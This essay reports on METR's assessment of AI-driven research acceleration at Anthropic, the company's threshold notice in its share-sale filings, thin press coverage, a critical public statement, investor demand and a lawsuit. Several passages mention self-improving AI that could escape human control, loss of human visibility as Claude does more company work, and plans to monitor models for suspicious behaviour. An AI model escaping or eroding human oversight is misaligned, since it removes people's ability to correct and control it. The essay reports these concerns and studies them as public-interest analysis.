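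METR published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence leans on an index that combines many test scores, and the result depends on how one analyses it:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
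| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two possible explanations for the 1.4, the most awkward of these figures. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its rivals'. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but cautions that tasks with clear answers may be a poor guide to messier work.

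Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, since a description of how to speed up AI research would help every competitor. Any company about to sell shares would also want to keep such information from competitors for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR did keep the right to say that redactions had been made and whether its conclusions depended on them.

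The Associated Press covered the assessment the same day. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) contrasted the finding with a September essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that had urged the industry to slow down. This made the story about Amodei's company doing the opposite of what he recommended, rather than about a growth rate. Chan and Huamani reported that Anthropic did not immediately comment. Their opening sentence was broader than METR's claim, which covered only well-specified tasks and gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

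### The threshold and what it requires

Anthropic gave three versions of its own account in about two weeks, in the documents it had to file before selling shares. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares them. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. On 10 November it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current ones.

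A company can meet the policy's threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic did not think it was close to having. The other is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. AI must be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. A system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, had said the day before that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card's statement is about a single model and the other is about where the company is heading.

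The threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. According to Zinner, the policy sets out plans to:

- record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models inside the company
- carry out ambitious security research
- assess systematically whether its models do what it intends
- get better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programmes combined
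- describe its progress in risk reports that are open to outside review

Stricter measures are still only recommendations for the whole industry. But when Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February, it kept a promise to delay models at about this level if it was clearly ahead of its rivals. An obvious question for a reporter was whether Anthropic believed it had such a lead.

Anthropic may have crossed the threshold earlier. Its August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, closer to 2 than most readers of the public version would have guessed. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.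 Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't. By November Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the threshold had been crossed, and argued this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

### Who reported the notice

A search of one news index for the 10 November notice returned nine articles. Only one, by Zinner in a small newsletter, reported the notice. Two covered the earlier "may imminently meet" wording, and the other six were copies of the AP story about METR, including Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). One index is a small sample, and longer articles about the share sale may have mentioned the notice in passing. But the search found six copies of a story from five days earlier, so it would probably have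 found a wire story about the notice if there had been one.

The two articles on the earlier wording treated it differently. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) led with the loss and put "new AI safety text" at the end of its summary. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese technology site DoNews, put the threshold in the headline. So the story was not too technical for a headline, but a reporter had to judge it to be the main news.

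Anthropic's *Announcements* page did not list the threshold, though it listed two new models on 9 November and the start of the company's roadshow, the round of presentations to investors, on 10 November. The notice was also easy to miss in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The first page gives the number of shares for sale and the expected price, which financial reporters were waiting for, while the risks start on page 29.

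The notice may also have seemed like old news. Anyone who had read the 2 November filing knew that the threshold was close, and those who had read about METR knew that progress had roughly doubled. The change from "may imminently meet" to "have met" was therefore a small step, and a trend can add up to a large change through steps that are each too small to report.

The month's most spectacular AI story came too late to explain the lack of coverage of the notice. On 20 November, ten days after the notice, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Understanding AI* reported it under the headline *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof could have crowded out follow-up stories about the notice, but reporters could also have used it as a reason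 to return to the subject, since it was striking evidence of what AI could contribute to research.

### Too much to read

A reporter who wanted to follow Anthropic's research speed-up would have had to keep up with at least seven new documents in 26 days:

| Date | Document | Competing news |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Registration statement for the share sale | The sale itself |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic's third-quarter loss; the midterms the next day |
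| 5 November | METR's assessment and its review of the August risk report | |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Launch of two models |
| 10 November | Second amendment, with the threshold notice | Price range and roadshow |
| 20 November | METR's report on time horizons | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis; the aftermath of the sale |

To make sense of them, the reporter would also have needed the safety policy and the August risk report. The risk section of the registration statement alone was 94 pages long, according to Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems*. At 500 words a page and 240 words a minute, reading it would take:

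94 × 500 ÷ 240 ≈ 196 minutes

That is over three hours for one section of one document. The text then changed twice, and the important changes were a few sentences long. Software that compares two texts could find them in seconds, but only if someone thought to run it.

Information overload affects which parts of a disclosure reach the public. In September Anthropic published a report of some 36,000 words on misuse of its models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's Threat Report Was Opened to a Different Page Almost Every Time* (2026) found that nine newsrooms led with seven different parts of it. The site is machine-run, so its count deserves some caution, but the pattern is believable. When outlets pick different findings, none is repeated enough to become prominent.

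Most people therefore depend on a few specialists who condense the documents. METR turned eleven weeks of access into a report with a central estimate. Lorica condensed that report into a two-minute read that still included the range and the redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised the report at greater length and added his view that "we are running out of time". The AP story then reached people who had read none of these.

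Evaluators also check a company's reasoning, which goes beyond summarizing it. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. This work depends on access that the company grants and can limit, and very few people do it. The one article in the sample that reported the threshold notice has a joint byline, Zinner and "Beacon Bot."

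### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short signed statement against Anthropic. The center had also organised the 2023 extinction statement, which Amodei signed. The new statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

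The range of signatories was more unusual than the accusation. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Max Tegmark, whose institute published the 2023 pause letter, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the ideas behind much AI safety work. Some signatories had a business interest in the matter because they run AI companies themselves.

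*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports three more specific charges by the organisers. They said that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that it had dropped its pause commitment in February, and that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, gives the first charge some support, as it found that self-improvement was the core of the business plan. The second is accurate, but the claim in the organisers' statement that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair, because the company gave *TIME* an exclusive interview about the change. "Quietly" better describes the threshold notice, which the statement doesn't mention. The third is harder to judge from a short summary, though Anthropic had supported California's SB 53.

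The statement asks readers to "reject" the company's attempt to gain power but doesn't say how. Like the extinction statement, it makes no specific demands, such as asking Anthropic to restore the pause commitment, investors to stay away or officials to act. The coalition behind it disagrees about almost everything else and may not have been able to agree on a demand.

Anthropic does not seem to have published a point-by-point reply. The closest thing to one is a remark Amodei made before ringing the Nasdaq opening bell, quoted in Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). He said there was a "gigantic difference" between how AI would go with little attention to safety and how it would go "if we are obsessed with safety". This restates the company's usual position but doesn't address the accusation that the company fails to live up to it.

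The statement had about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), and more than 1,000 by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The share sale gave the media a reason to cover the campaign, but it also competed with the campaign for coverage.

### What investors' demand shows

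On 10 November, Anthropic expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised about $61 billion at the midpoint. Eight days later it sold about 980 million at $83. NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) put the total at more than $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion of that went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), which also mentions investors' worries about a bubble and the wider risks of AI.

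Nobody knows what the share price would have been without the two months of alarm, so the price doesn't show that the alarm had no effect on investors. It is also weak evidence of the statement's effect, because the statement came out on the day Anthropic set the price, after investors had already had eight days of presentations.

More importantly, investors and the public were asking different questions. Investors wanted to know whether the shares would gain value, so the faster research that Anthropic listed as a danger was also a reason to buy. Harm to people who own no shares lowers the share price only if the company is likely to pay for it through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. The risk of extinction would hardly affect the price even if investors took it seriously, because nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen.

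The buyers were also a small group compared with the public. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, $81.3 billion bought about 5 per cent of the company. A few thousand funds could supply that much even if most Americans wanted AI to slow down, as polls that autumn suggested. The strong demand does show that investors did not yet expect public worry to make governments impose expensive restrictions soon. Their view was sensible given what Washington had done since September.

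The new shareholders will have little power to demand either caution or recklessness. The founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake, can generally choose most of the board.

### Risk disclosures and a lawsuit

Selling shares did bring one binding duty, because American securities law lets investors sue a company whose registration statement contains important falsehoods or leaves out important facts. This is probably why the threshold notice appeared in a filing but not in Anthropic's newsroom. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the company's work, to the point where people might struggle to understand and control them. The same warning in a blog post would have carried less legal risk if it proved misleading.

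But the duty is to inform investors of the danger, not to reduce it. Disclosing a risk protects a company against later complaints from shareholders, so lawyers have every reason to list everything, and the filing lists loss of control in the same 94 pages as ordinary business hazards. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger, mentioned existential risk only briefly and was meant to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

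Two days after the notice, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

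The plaintiffs are asking for more than the 2023 pause letter called for, and they are asking a court, which could order it. The suit will probably fail, because a judge would have to treat a possible future catastrophe as an unfair business practice and then halt an industry that Congress has chosen not to restrain. Still, the companies have to answer in court, and if the case gets past the early stages, the plaintiffs could ask for internal documents, perhaps including some of what Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

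The suit may also change what executives are willing to say. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence helped to draw attention in September, and plaintiffs can now quote remarks like it. Company lawyers are likely to advise against such candour in public, while securities law gives companies reason to keep the warnings in their filings. If executives follow that advice, the public will hear less about the danger from the people building AI, and more of what those people know will appear deep in these documents.
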